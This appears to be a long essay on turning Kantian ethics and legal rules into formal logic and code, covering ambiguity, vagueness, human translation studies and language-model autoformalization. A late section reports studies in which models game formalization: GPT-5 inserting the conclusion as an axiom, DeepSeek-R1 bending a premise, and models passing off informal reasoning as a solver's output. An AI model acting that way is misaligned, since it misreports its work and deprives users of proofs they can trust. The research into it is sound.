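Critics of Kant have objected that a ban on lying would also ban jokes, since both may involve saying something false. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard answered that a lie works only if someone believes it, while a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. If everyone told falsehoods about some matter, nobody would believe what anyone said about it, so the liar's goal would fail but the joker's would not. Singh encodes this loss of trust as an assumption, defines lies and jokes by whether the speaker's goal requires being believed, and uses Isabelle to derive the expected results, that lying is forbidden and joking is allowed.

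However, the printed proof that lying is prohibited does not use the definition of a lie or the assumption about trust. It needs only the assumptions that the maxim is well formed and that its circumstances hold. The reason is the definition of "well formed", which Singh introduced to exclude maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". It requires the following to hold in every world:

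¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A)

A conditional of this kind is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. A maxim is therefore well formed only if, in every world, the circumstances hold, the person does not act and the goal fails. Nobody in that position wills the maxim, so "if everyone willed it, it would not be effective" is true because its first part is false. The axiom then prohibits every well-formed maxim, including "When my plants are dry, I will water them to keep them alive".

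This undermines the verdict on joking too. Singh's proof assumes that the joker's maxim is well formed, so the axiom prohibits it. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the assumptions of the proof contradict the axiom, and anything follows from a contradiction. Requiring the act and goal to fail in at least one world where the circumstances hold, rather than in every world, would match the breakfast example better, but someone would then have to recheck that the axiom and the two verdicts are consistent.

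The murderer at the door is an older problem for Kant. Bill wants to kill Sara, who is hiding in your house, and he asks you where she is. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the answers, so the formula seems to forbid the lie that would save her. Korsgaard replied that Bill must hide his intentions and assume you don't know them. You are therefore lying to a liar, and the lie would still work if everyone told it, because Bill would not suspect it. If a murderer announces his plan, Korsgaard advises refusing to answer.

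Singh adds three common-sense assumptions to encode this reasoning: that Bill won't search the house if he believes you, that people don't believe a statement they think is a lie, and that people notice when everyone follows a maxim. Isabelle verifies that the lie is permissible, but Singh notes that the proof doesn't use these assumptions. The system therefore reaches Korsgaard's verdict without using her reason for it.

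Singh also ran eight tests on the encoding, which passed all of them, while an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two and the logic without Kant's formula passed none. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Singh used the tests while developing the encoding. Several tests check whether the system can prohibit something, but none checks whether it permits an ordinary harmless act. Such a test would have revealed the problem with well-formed maxims.

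### One act, several maxims

Even a correct encoding would need someone to describe the act. Suppose John Doe is short of cash and makes a false promise to get a loan. One description of his maxim is "When I am short of cash, I will make a false promise to get easy money". If everyone short of cash did this, lenders would stop believing such promises, so the maxim fails. Another is "When my name is John Doe, I will make a false promise to get easy money". If everyone followed that maxim, only the few people called John Doe would make false promises, and lenders would go on believing such promises, so the same act passes.

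The wording of a maxim can also make a harmless act fail the test. Suppose a man who wants to share his life with another man adopts the maxim "When I am a man, I will marry a man". Critics of Kant worry that this could not be a universal law, since it would end sexual reproduction. Kantians answer that the real maxim is "When I love a man, I will marry him", which passes. Singh points out that choosing this version requires knowing that people generally marry for love, and admits that the system cannot determine which circumstances are morally relevant.

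Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to avoid the problem by leaving circumstances out. In this version, a maxim has only an act and a purpose, and a universal law replaces the names in it with variables. This blocks John Doe's excuse, but it also removes the circumstances that Korsgaard's answer about the murderer depends on, unless the translator puts them in the description of the act, as in "lie to a liar". The same act can still be described in more than one way. Olson acknowledges that a murder might pass as "destroys a collection of cells", and that choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgement.

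Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, offer a more practical answer by requiring the maxim to state the most general reasons the agent takes to justify the act. A thief who would take anything he could get away with cannot limit his maxim to watches. John Doe cannot mention his name in his maxim unless he really thinks it justifies the promise. For an autonomous vehicle, they treat the software's designer as the agent. This suits a rule-based machine, whose rules already list the conditions for each action, but the designer still has to choose those conditions and state the reasons honestly.

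*Kantian Deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) proposes that transformer models, the neural networks behind current language models, could pick out the morally relevant facts. It argues that they can fill the role of practical judgement without being moral agents. These models may well describe a situation better than a fixed set of rules would. But if a model omits the fact that makes an act wrong, the act will count as permissible in the logic, and the proof will not reveal the omission.

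### Facts about a world where everyone does it

Applying the logic also requires knowing what would happen if everyone adopted the maxim. Kim and colleagues keep this question separate from the ethics. Their principle turns each maxim into a "test proposition", and observation determines whether that proposition is true. For example, a maxim might say that an ambulance should use its siren whenever that would get it there sooner. The test proposition is that sirens could still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip. If a survey shows that most drivers would then ignore sirens, the maxim fails. A maxim that also required a patient to be in danger would probably pass, since drivers would still have good reason to give way.

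This separation shows which claims are factual, but those claims still have to be true. For false promising, Olson assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody breaks them. This assumption is false, and it also makes the universal law unnecessary. Under it, the borrower's own false promise destroys everyone's trust and defeats her purpose, so the contradiction follows even if nobody else makes a false promise. Olson recognizes that promising survives occasional failures, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

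The universal law does matter in Olson's next example. Karli plans to murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. If everyone did this, someone who wanted the same job would murder Karli, so her plan would fail.

In the last example, Karli decides never to help anyone, to have more time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so if her maxim were a universal law, nobody would help anybody. But Olson assumes that all agents need help to stay alive, and one has to be alive to want anything. Karli's maxim therefore conflicts with a condition of having any purpose, whereas in the murder case the conflict was with her particular purpose. Olson uses this difference to distinguish duties that require a specific act or omission from duties that leave room for choice, such as helping others. Singh's encoding does not capture this Kantian distinction. However, Olson's formula expresses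 a duty to help someone for the purpose of having leisure time, which Kant would hardly have accepted as the motive for helping people. This happens because the definition of obligation keeps the purpose of the rejected maxim.

### Whose Kant is in the machine?

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction in Kant's test. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if nobody could perform the act in a world where everyone tried to. On the teleological reading, it fails if universalizing it would conflict with purposes that rational beings naturally have. On Korsgaard's practical reading, it fails if the act would no longer achieve its goal. Singh and Olson both use the practical reading.

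They have a good reason for this choice. Suppose a mother kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Killing remains possible even if everyone does it, so the logical reading does not forbid it. On the practical reading, her maxim fails, because in a world where mothers did this her own mother might have killed her as a baby. But preferring a reading because it gives the right verdict means relying on moral judgements that the formula was supposed to supply. Singh calls Korsgaard's reading "canonical" and these debates close to settled, while Olson describes philosophers as divided. A proof in either system is faithful to at most one interpretation of Kant.

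Singh mainly aims to give machines nuanced, explainable moral reasoning, but adds that formalization can also help philosophers. While building the system, Singh found that the Formula of Universal Law leads to a contradiction unless it excludes badly formed maxims, a condition the literature had not discussed. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found premises that Gewirth had left unstated. Formalization helps in this way even where the encodings have faults, because anyone can inspect a published definition and work out what follows from it. Those faults would have been much harder to find in a prose commentary.

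Stating one reading precisely does not show that it is the right one, however. LogiKEy makes it fairly easy to encode several readings and compare their verdicts, as van Berkel and colleagues did for the Mīmāṃsā authors. Killing for revenge would be a good first case. If everyone killed for revenge, killing would still be an effective way to end an enemy's life, so the practical reading does not easily forbid it. The teleological reading can forbid it if happiness is one of our natural purposes, but the translator would then have to add that claim as an axiom.

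## Ambiguity, vague terms and context when people write rules as code

Even a notice on a library wall can force a translator to choose between readings, as a difficult argument in Kant does. Rules lose content when translated into a formula for four main reasons: the sentence structure may be ambiguous, a term may be vague, the meaning may depend on who issued the rule and on what occasion, and the rule may rely on unwritten assumptions. The best evidence comes from modern law, because researchers have given people a rule and recorded what they did with it.

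### Sentences with more than one structure

Suppose an archive admits "students or teachers with a card". Let s stand for "the visitor is a student", t for "the visitor is a teacher" and c for "the visitor has a card". The rule could mean s ∨ (t ∧ c), which admits a student without a card, or (s ∨ t) ∧ c, which does not.

"Unless" causes more trouble. Allen and Saxon (1994), in *Controlling Inadvertent Ambiguity in the Logical Structure of Legal Drafting*, discuss an invented company rule that a board member "shall not vote" for officers unless present at the meeting. With v for "the member votes" and p for "the member is present", they offer two readings:

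- F(v/¬p). A member who is absent must not vote.
- F(v/¬p) ∧ O(v/p). A member who is absent must not vote, and a member who is present must vote.

Most people would probably prefer a reading between these, on which members who attend may vote but need not.

"Shall not" has four readings, because it can concern a duty, a legal power or both. Suppose absent members "shall not vote" and one of them posts a ballot. If she has only a duty not to vote, she has broken a rule but her vote may still count. If she has no power to vote, the ballot is void, whether or not she did wrong. Standard deontic logic (SDL) has no symbol for legal power, so it can't specify whether a program should count the ballot.

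These choices multiply quickly. Researchers in law and computing have often used the library regulations of Imperial College, London, as a test case. Visser, van Kralingen and Bench-Capon (1997), in *A Method for the Development of Legal Knowledge Systems*, give the text, which comes to this:

1. Borrowers must fill in a separate form for each volume.
2. They should return books by the date due.
3. They must not exceed their allowance of books on loan at any one time.
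4. The library will not issue books to borrowers who have books overdue.

Allen and Saxon (1993) put the number of structural readings of the four-sentence regulations at 2,560 in *A-Hohfeld*, their language of defined legal terms such as "duty" and "power". Nine independent choices between two readings and one choice among five would be enough to produce that many (2⁹ × 5 = 2,560). The total depends on how finely the language distinguishes legal relations, and it presumably includes readings that no librarian would consider.

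Some of the choices matter in practice, though. Visser and colleagues point out that rule 3 can be read as forbidding the borrower to exceed the allowance or as forbidding the librarian to issue a book to someone who has reached it. If an undergraduate with an allowance of six leaves with a seventh book, the undergraduate has broken the rule on the first reading and the librarian has on the second. The count of 2,560 also leaves out questions about what the words refer to. The regulations mention both "volumes" and "books", and Visser and colleagues treat them as the same thing, so a three-volume novel would use up half the undergraduate's allowance.

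Treaties have the same problem as library notices. Allen and Saxon found 30 precise readings of a single article in the treaty that founded the European Economic Community. The article covers measures that the Community needs but that the treaty provides no powers to take. On some readings the Council must take such measures, and on others it may choose whether to.

After nearly four decades of reading legal texts, Allen and Saxon concluded that drafters mostly create structural ambiguity by accident. Vague words are more often deliberate, because they help politicians compromise and let courts adapt the law later. This conclusion rests on professional experience rather than a survey, but it gives translators a reason to treat ambiguity and vagueness differently. Removing an accidental ambiguity may help everyone, but replacing a deliberately vague word takes a decision away from the people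 who were supposed to make it.

Routen and Bench-Capon (1991) explain that Allen first formalized legislation to disambiguate it, since writing a formula forces the writer to choose one reading. This is useful to a drafter, who knows which reading was intended. Someone translating another person's text can choose the wrong one, and the finished formula won't show that there was a choice. *Legal interpretation in expert systems* (Poulin, Bratley and colleagues, 1993) says that most rule-based systems gave each provision a single interpretation, although lawyers know that many provisions have several. *More IA needed in AI* (Allen and Saxon, 1991) describes a prototype that instead helped users deal with the alternative interpretations.

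### Vehicles in the park

In 1958, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Its structure is simple. If V(x) means "x is a vehicle" and b(x) means "someone brings x into the park", the rule is V(x) → F(b(x)). The difficulty is in defining V:

- V(x) ↔ x has wheels and carries a person.
- V(x) ↔ x has a motor.

Both definitions cover a car, but only the one about wheels covers a bicycle or a baby carriage. Allen and Saxon imagine someone adding a steering wheel to the baby carriage, then a battery to drive it, then a noisy engine. At some stage it becomes a vehicle under the rule, but the people who wrote the rule didn't decide which stage. Hart held that general words have a core of settled cases, such as the car, and a surrounding area where a judge has to choose. He later called this feature of language open texture.

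The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the core depends on what the rule is for. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning has fallen asleep sitting upright. Another man has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger is asleep, but the rule seems aimed at the man with the pillow.

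A defender of Hart can answer that the rule does cover the truck, and that the town should grant an exception. This keeps the rule predictable but requires someone with the authority to grant exceptions. If Hart is right, a program built from the specification can decide the core cases and pass the rest to a person. If Fuller is right, a case that looks clear from its description may still need a person, and the program can't identify which cases these are.

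The rule about vehicles doesn't state its purpose, so writing a purpose into the formula doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Its purpose could be to keep the park quiet or to keep people safe. An electric car driven slowly is nearly silent but can still run someone over, so the two purposes may lead to different verdicts. Śabara's appeal to the overall purpose of the Veda had the same difficulty.

### Who is speaking, and when

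A teacher tells her class at the start of an exam, "Nobody leaves the room." Let L(x, t) mean "x leaves the room at time t". A translator who has only the sentence might write this:

∀x∀t F(L(x, t))

That forbids everyone to leave, for ever, including the teacher. The pupils understand something closer to this:

∀x∀t ((Pupil(x) ∧ Exam(t)) → F(L(x, t)))

The sentence contains none of the added words. The pupils know them from who is speaking and what is about to happen. If a caretaker said the same sentence during a gas leak in the corridor, it would apply to everybody until the air was safe.

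In written law, a word's meaning also depends on context and can differ between statutes. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) note in *Code-ifying the Law* that the United States Code defines "child" several dozen times. For inheritance, a child is somebody's son or daughter, so a fifty-year-old woman can be one. For buying alcohol, a child is a person below a certain age. A translator who used a single definition throughout would wrongly deny the woman an inheritance or bar her from buying alcohol.

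### What nobody wrote down

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour has a plain structure and an exact number, and a driver doesn't need to know who put up the sign. But someone who wants to issue tickets also has to know what counts as one offence:

- Each moment at which speed > 55 is an offence.
- Each unbroken period during which speed > 55 is an offence.

Suppose a car records its speed once a second, and the driver goes 58 mph in a 55 mph zone for two minutes. A program that counts every reading over the limit as a violation issues 120 tickets, while one that counts each continuous period of speeding issues one. If the program also allows a tolerance of five miles per hour, as a police officer might, it issues none. Deontic logic doesn't help here, because F(speed > 55) specifies what is forbidden but not how to count violations.

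In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Conti and Hartzog presented an experiment on this problem. They and two colleagues had asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. The task looked easy because speeding is a strict-liability offence, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains, so the programs didn't have to work out what the driver knew or intended.

Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the set-up. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the US Military Academy at West Point. They received speed data for a drive of about an hour, taken from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and a realistic set of speed limits that the researchers had put together by hand. Each student worked separately and had two weeks to write a program that detected violations and issued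 mock tickets.

Three groups received different instructions. One had to implement "the letter of the law". Another received a written specification, checked by a computer scientist and an attorney, and a spoken briefing on it. Ars Technica's account of the third group is garbled, but Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) contrasts the letter of the law with its intent, so this group may have had to follow the intent.

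Robohub reports that programs written to issue speeding tickets produced different numbers of tickets, even though the speeds and limits were exact. Some of the students who had followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The programmers had to decide whether to tolerate small excesses, whether a run of readings above the limit was one offence or many, and whether speeding for longer was more serious. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she would agree if she could secretly exempt herself.

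The experiment shows that exact data and a numerical limit can still leave choices that change the result. It is weaker evidence of how much competent translators disagree. Some of the variation came from giving the groups different instructions, so only differences within a group bear on the rule itself, and some of those could be programming mistakes. The students worked on one car's journey and had no legal training, so professional developers who could consult a lawyer might have differed less. The researchers recommended careful specifications and rigorous testing, and thought that someone with rule-making authority should make the decisions.

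### A bankruptcy statute in fifteen versions

Escher and colleagues used a harder text, part of the US Bankruptcy Code, and watched the whole process. They recruited 19 computer scientists, all students or recent graduates with industry experience, and six law students. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight in pairs, and six each with a law student, making 15 teams. Each team had up to five hours, including a warm-up exercise, to build a web tool that would ask people about their debts and predict how that part of the Code applied to them.

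Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the excerpt lists some that it doesn't, including debts for fraud, child support, and money received for education. Bankruptcy does cancel educational debts if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". The researchers chose the excerpt because it contains both a settled element and an unsettled one. Courts all agree that a judge should consider each debt separately, but they disagree about what undue hardship means.

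Only two of the 15 tools handled the settled element correctly. Let S(d) mean "d is a debt for child support" and D(d) mean "bankruptcy cancels d". The courts' reading corresponds to the first of these formulas, but several teams built something more like the second:

- ∀d (S(d) → ¬D(d)). Bankruptcy cancels no debt for child support.
- ∃d S(d) → ∀d ¬D(d). If a person has a debt for child support, bankruptcy cancels none of that person's debts.

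Their tools showed no more questions about debts once a user reported owing child support, so a parent who also had a student loan might never learn that a court could cancel it. Other teams combined separate items in the list and concluded that people could escape a debt for fraud by going back to college. One participant said this didn't seem right, but added, "that seems like what it's saying."

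The teams dealt with undue hardship in very different ways:

| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so no educational debt could be cancelled | 1 | 0 |
| Left the user to decide what it meant | 6 | 0 |
| Took a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Made the courts' tests stricter | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

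Working with a law student helped people notice that "undue hardship" was ambiguous. All six teams that mixed law students and computer scientists recognized the ambiguity, and none of the other teams did. The law students spent a median of about 31 minutes on legal research, compared with about seven for the computer scientists.

Adding a law student to a team didn't produce noticeably better tools. One of the six mixed teams got the settled element right, compared with one of the other nine. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but adding one was clearly not enough. The law students who discussed the law itself described it correctly, but the meaning was lost when they passed it on. Most wrote an outline or drew a flowchart, which their partners treated as complete instructions. One outline didn't specify whether the tool should stop or continue after a "yes". In half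 of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student and the computer scientist kept returning to the meaning of the statute. The law student learned enough about the code to write the final instructions as a series of if-statements.

Some of the law students also changed the law on purpose, because they thought a computer needed sharp boundaries. Most courts ask whether repayment would leave the debtor unable to maintain a "minimal" standard of living. Many students replaced this test with the federal poverty line, which is easy to compute. But courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line and accepted that a debtor may spend a little on recreation or a pet. The tools would therefore have turned away people whom a judge might have helped.

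The participants were poor judges of their own work. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks record their tool's output as the outcome of a case. None of the six law students agreed to this, although four would have put the tool on an advice website.

Escher and colleagues acknowledge that short sessions with inexperienced teams resemble a hackathon more than the work of a company with years to refine its product. But they mention that mistakes like these do reach the public, as when a Colorado benefits system asked food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a term that appeared in none of the relevant legal texts.

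### Translating only the clear parts

One response is to automate only laws that already apply predictably. Escher and colleagues attribute the best-known version of this idea to the legal scholar Harry Surden. Income tax is a standard example, because officials have little freedom to reach different conclusions from the same figures. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language that follows the French tax code clause by clause and is well suited to proving programs correct.

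The proposal is sensible, but it assumes that people can recognize clear law before they translate it. The evidence on this is mixed. Law students could spot a vague term when computer scientists could not, so legal training helps. It probably helps less with ambiguous structure, since even professional drafters create most of that by accident. People can also overlook the judgements built into software they are used to. At the conference where Conti and Hartzog spoke, Surden himself pointed out that the tax program TurboTax contains many judgements that the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

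Escher and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody can know in advance whether a translation of a particular law will be accurate. Choosing clear law doesn't prevent mistakes, but it reduces the risk by making them much easier to find. The researchers could mark 13 of the tools as wrong because the courts agree about separate debts. A single test case, a person who owes both child support and a student loan, would have exposed many of the errors. In the Prius example, no test could have shown how many tickets the driver deserved until someone decided what an offence was.

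An easy way to look for hidden choices is to have several people translate the same rule separately and compare their programs on test cases. If the results differ, either a translator has made a mistake or the rule leaves something open. Matching results are weaker evidence, because more than one team independently reached the same wrong idea about fraud and college.

### From modern statutes to ancient texts

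Structural ambiguity is at least as old as the Torah. The Talmud reports that Rabbi Issi ben Yehuda listed five verses whose grammar nobody could settle. In one of them, Moses tells Joshua to fight Amalek and says that he himself will stand on the hilltop. The word "tomorrow" comes between the two clauses and could modify either one.

The rabbis also faced the programmers' question of how to count offences, and the Mishnah gives a translator more guidance on it than the speed limit did. It discusses a person who unknowingly does forbidden work on several Sabbaths. Someone who has forgotten that the Sabbath exists owes one offering in total, but someone who knows about the Sabbath and has lost track of the days owes one for each Sabbath. A complete record of the person's actions would not be enough to calculate the number of offerings, because it depends on what they had forgotten.

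Allen and Saxon's distinction between accidental and deliberate imprecision applies less well to the Vedas, because it depends on the text having a drafter and Mīmāṃsā authors recognized none. A translator who dismissed an awkward Vedic phrase as a drafting slip would therefore be departing from the Mīmāṃsā tradition.

The error rates don't apply to the formalization of Mīmāṃsā either. Its team included a Sanskritist and spent years on the work, so they were unlikely to make the kind of mistake that students make in an afternoon. But their mistakes are harder to detect, because the commentators on the Śyena sacrifice disagreed with one another, whereas Escher and colleagues could compare the tools with what American courts do.

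Distance in time makes the problem of context worse. One computer scientist looked up "dependents", found a page about tax law and didn't realize that bankruptcy law defines the word differently. A modern reader with a dictionary can make the same mistake with an Arabic word. The jurists' analogy from grape wine to date wine is necessary only if *khamr* means grape wine. If it means anything that intoxicates, the Qur'an's ban already covers date wine. Whoever chooses the predicate for *khamr* would therefore settle an old dispute between jurists without mentioning it.

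Institutions have changed too. The Qur'an's penalty for manslaughter is freeing a Muslim slave. A formula for this penalty would still be well formed today, even though nobody could lawfully own a slave to free. The Qur'an provides an alternative, a two-month fast, for anyone who does not find the means. That condition originally applied to particular offenders. It now has to cover everyone, and a jurist has to make that extension before a translator can treat it as part of the rule.

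## Language models as translators of legal text

Only two of the 15 teams that turned a bankruptcy statute into software got its settled part right. Experts are more careful but slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) reports informal estimates that an experienced coder can encode four or five pages of law a day. Researchers therefore want language models to do the translating, a task they call autoformalization. Guido Governatori, who works on defeasible rules, and Agata Ciabattoni, one of the logicians who formalized the Mīmāṃsā principles, both worked on the study.

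### From a rule to a checked formula

Most systems follow roughly these steps:

1. A program or a model splits the text into short passages.
2. A language model chooses predicates for each passage and writes formulas.
3. A parser checks the syntax and returns any error messages, so that the model can try again.
4. A solver, which determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, looks for contradictions and works out what follows in particular cases.
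5. A person or another program compares the formulas with the source.

Suppose an allotment society has the rule "Members may light a bonfire only after sunset." Let s stand for "the sun has set" and b for "a member lights a bonfire". A language model might write P(b/s), which means that a bonfire is permitted given that the sun has set. The formula has valid syntax, contradicts nothing, and gives the right answer about a bonfire at ten in the evening. But the society wrote the rule to stop people lighting fires during the day, which requires F(b/¬s), meaning that a bonfire is forbidden given that the sun has not set. With only P(b/s), a program has no rule about noon, and if it treats whatever is not forbidden as permitted, it will allow a bonfire then.

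The first four steps cannot catch this mistake, because none of them compares the formula with the English. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, distinguish the standard for saying that a text and a formula mean the same from the check that a computer can run, which only approximates that standard.

### How often the translations match

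Horner and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 22 passages about complaints from the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. The models had to write rules in defeasible deontic logic, which combines duties and permissions with a ranking of rules that conflict. The researchers checked whether each translation covered the whole passage, and whether each rule had valid syntax, the right meaning, the right deontic operator, the right conditions and sensible predicate names. A rule that failed one check also failed the later ones, and an incomplete translation lost half its score.

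One study compared rules that language models wrote from legal text with 52 rules written by experts. The best set-ups reproduced 36 of the expert rules in full. Among these, the reasoning model o3 wrote 57 rules in total, while a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o wrote 45. The models never confused an obligation with a permission or a prohibition in this comparison.

Matching the experts is an imperfect measure, though. One clause requires a supplier to explain its priorities to customers who are unhappy with the timetable and to those who ask for urgent treatment. The experts left out the second group, so models that included it lost marks. Experts also rarely match one another. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders separately translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act, and only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After the coders settled on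 a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. These texts were different from the ones the models translated, and GPT-4o's retraining used 44 other passages from the same dataset it was tested on, so the models' 69% does not show that they translate better than people.

Translating tax forms gives much better results. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had models translate US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code, with one function for each box on a form. They ran the code on sample tax returns and had the model rewrite any function that filled in its box incorrectly. They then tested the finished program on 51 accountant-written returns that the system had not seen. With GPT-6, the program completed every return correctly. The same model got at most 66% right when it filled in the 2025 returns directly, even with web search.

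The repairs mattered less for GPT-6 than this contrast suggests, since its first attempt at the code already got all of the 2024 returns and 95% of the 2025 returns right. They mattered more for Claude Opus 5.5, whose accuracy on the 2025 returns rose from 52.5% to 85% with this method and to 95% with a more general kind of debugging. The small model Qwen 3.6 8B got none right with any method.

A perfect score on the 51 returns leaves part of the program untested, because they exercised only about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths that depend on facts such as marital status. For a stricter check, Han and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5's translations of 50 boxes with a reference program. They proved 43 equivalent for every possible input and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. Six of these differences came from the model's mistakes and the seventh from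 a mistake in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

Tax forms suit this method because officials have already done most of the interpreting. A statute may leave the meaning of a word open, but the form based on it specifies which numbers an ordinary taxpayer should add. The forms have less legal authority than the statute, and a perfect translation of a form would reproduce any error officials made in interpreting the statute. The result therefore shows how well models can translate law after someone has settled what it means.

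### Four kinds of error

Some translations apply a condition to the wrong people or things. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, describe an invented manufacturer that hires a health provider to examine its machine operators. European data protection law lets health professionals process medical data for occupational medicine. The manufacturer's personnel department also wants the workers' anxiety scores and details of their medication. The system treated the whole programme as one unit and concluded that the department could use the data too. Let M(c) mean "c is processing the data for occupational medicine" and A(c) mean "this exception allows c to process the data". The law corresponds to the first of these formulas, but the system's conclusion amounts to the second:

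- ∀c (M(c) → A(c)). Whoever processes the data for occupational medicine may do so.
- ∃c M(c) → ∀c A(c). If anyone processes the data for occupational medicine, everyone may process it.

Several of the bankruptcy teams made the same mistake when they let one debt for child support decide the fate of all the others.

Missing rules and exceptions are another common problem. Under the telecommunications code, a supplier must not close a complaint unless the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. One model wrote four permissions to close a complaint but omitted the general duty to keep it open, the same mistake as in the bonfire example. The permissions based on the other clauses also failed, because the model created a predicate for "the supplier has complied with clause (c)" but never used it when translating clause (c), so the condition could not be met.

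The translation would need a ranking of the rules as well as the missing duty. When the consumer consents, the duty to keep the complaint open and the permission to close it both apply, and in defeasible deontic logic neither conclusion follows until someone ranks one rule above the other. Horner and colleagues left rankings for future work because few occurred in their data, so their scores are weak evidence of how well models would translate conflicting commands such as those about the Śyena sacrifice.

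Models also invent predicates. The experts used one predicate, *resolvable15Days*, wherever a rule in the code depended on whether a supplier could resolve a complaint within 15 days. The models wrote *resolveIn15Days* in one passage and *resolvedBy15Days* in another. Although a reader can see that these belong together, a program treats them as unrelated, so a fact recorded under one name does not trigger a rule that uses the other. Some models produced as many as 96 predicates where the experts had 69. Giving the models a list of their earlier predicates made their output worse, because they then reused predicates where they did not belong.

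Errors are hardest to judge when the model adds an unstated background fact. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied such facts in confidentiality agreements. One agreement says that the recipient may use information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. Most readers would infer that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, but this assumes that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, they found that 89 of those labelled in the original dataset as following from the text or contradicting it did neither without an extra assumption.

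Such assumptions are often reasonable, and lawyers could hardly read a contract without them, but a model can add bad ones just as easily. One model, given a clause requiring a party to return materials on request, added axioms about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract, none of which was in the clause. People also find it hard to judge whether a conclusion follows from the text or needs something more. Two annotators gave the same label in 81% of cases, and this was what they mostly disagreed about.

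*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) uses a language model to translate traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language. Before writing any formulas, the model describes the implied scene in plain language, for example that the markings on a stretch of road make it illegal to cross into the oncoming lane to overtake. The facts it adds may be wrong, but readers can see them and object.

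### Bending a formula to reach an answer

A model that has to prove something could change the premises until the proof works. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, call this formalization gaming. They define it as an error that lets a proof succeed when it would have failed with a faithful translation, regardless of what the model intended.

Researchers gave 303 logic problems in ordinary English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and had them write the premises, the conclusion and a proof in the proof assistant Lean. They told the models to prove the conclusion true in some runs and false in others. If the premises are consistent and translated faithfully, at most one of these two proofs can succeed. The researchers also tried hinting to the models that a literal translation might not be enough.

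When the models wrote everything in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. The models usually reported failure when they could not prove what they were told to prove. The hint seems to have had some effect. Unfaithful translations accounted for about 35% of the wrong answers with the hint and 16% without it, but the counts were small (17 and 12 cases).

The results changed when the researchers fixed the premises before asking for a proof. GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs, most often the conclusion itself. It tended to do this after failing to find a proof. Comparing the premises before and after immediately reveals the change. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever altered the fixed premises, but it sometimes mistranslated them initially. In one problem, it turned a premise about where someone had won into one about which event they had won, which was what it had to prove. Its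 written reasoning included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

These were general logic puzzles and both models are now old, so the rates do not carry over to law or to current systems. The finding of no systematic gaming depended partly on the judgment of another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which missed at least one clear error in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. But the two-stage result is a warning for anyone who builds a specification this way, because a later step can silently change what an earlier step settled.

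Wang and colleagues found a related problem that is easier to fix. They asked five models to translate contract clauses into logic, run a solver on the result and report its verdict. The models often reported that a conclusion followed from the text or contradicted it, when running the solver showed neither. They had reasoned informally and presented the answer as the solver's. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding Qwen2.5-72B's unusable code lowers its rate to 28.6%. An engineer can prevent this problem by having an ordinary program run the solver and record the output.

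However, the informal answers were often more accurate than the solver's. Claude Sonnet 4.6's informal answers were correct 83% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the solver running on the model's own formulas. All of that model's code eventually ran, so crashes do not explain the difference. The formulas most likely left out something the model could still take from the English. For two of the other models, the solver was less accurate than answering "neither" every time, which would have scored 48%.

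Some systems add premises by design. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 103 arguments, nearly half about medical ethics. Each argument had premises, a conclusion and an explanation linking them. Each model translated the arguments, and Isabelle/HOL tried to prove them. If a proof failed, the model revised the explanation, up to three times. The researchers repeated this in first-order logic, in standard deontic logic (SDL, which they call KD) and in two dyadic deontic logics, one of them by Carmo and Jones.

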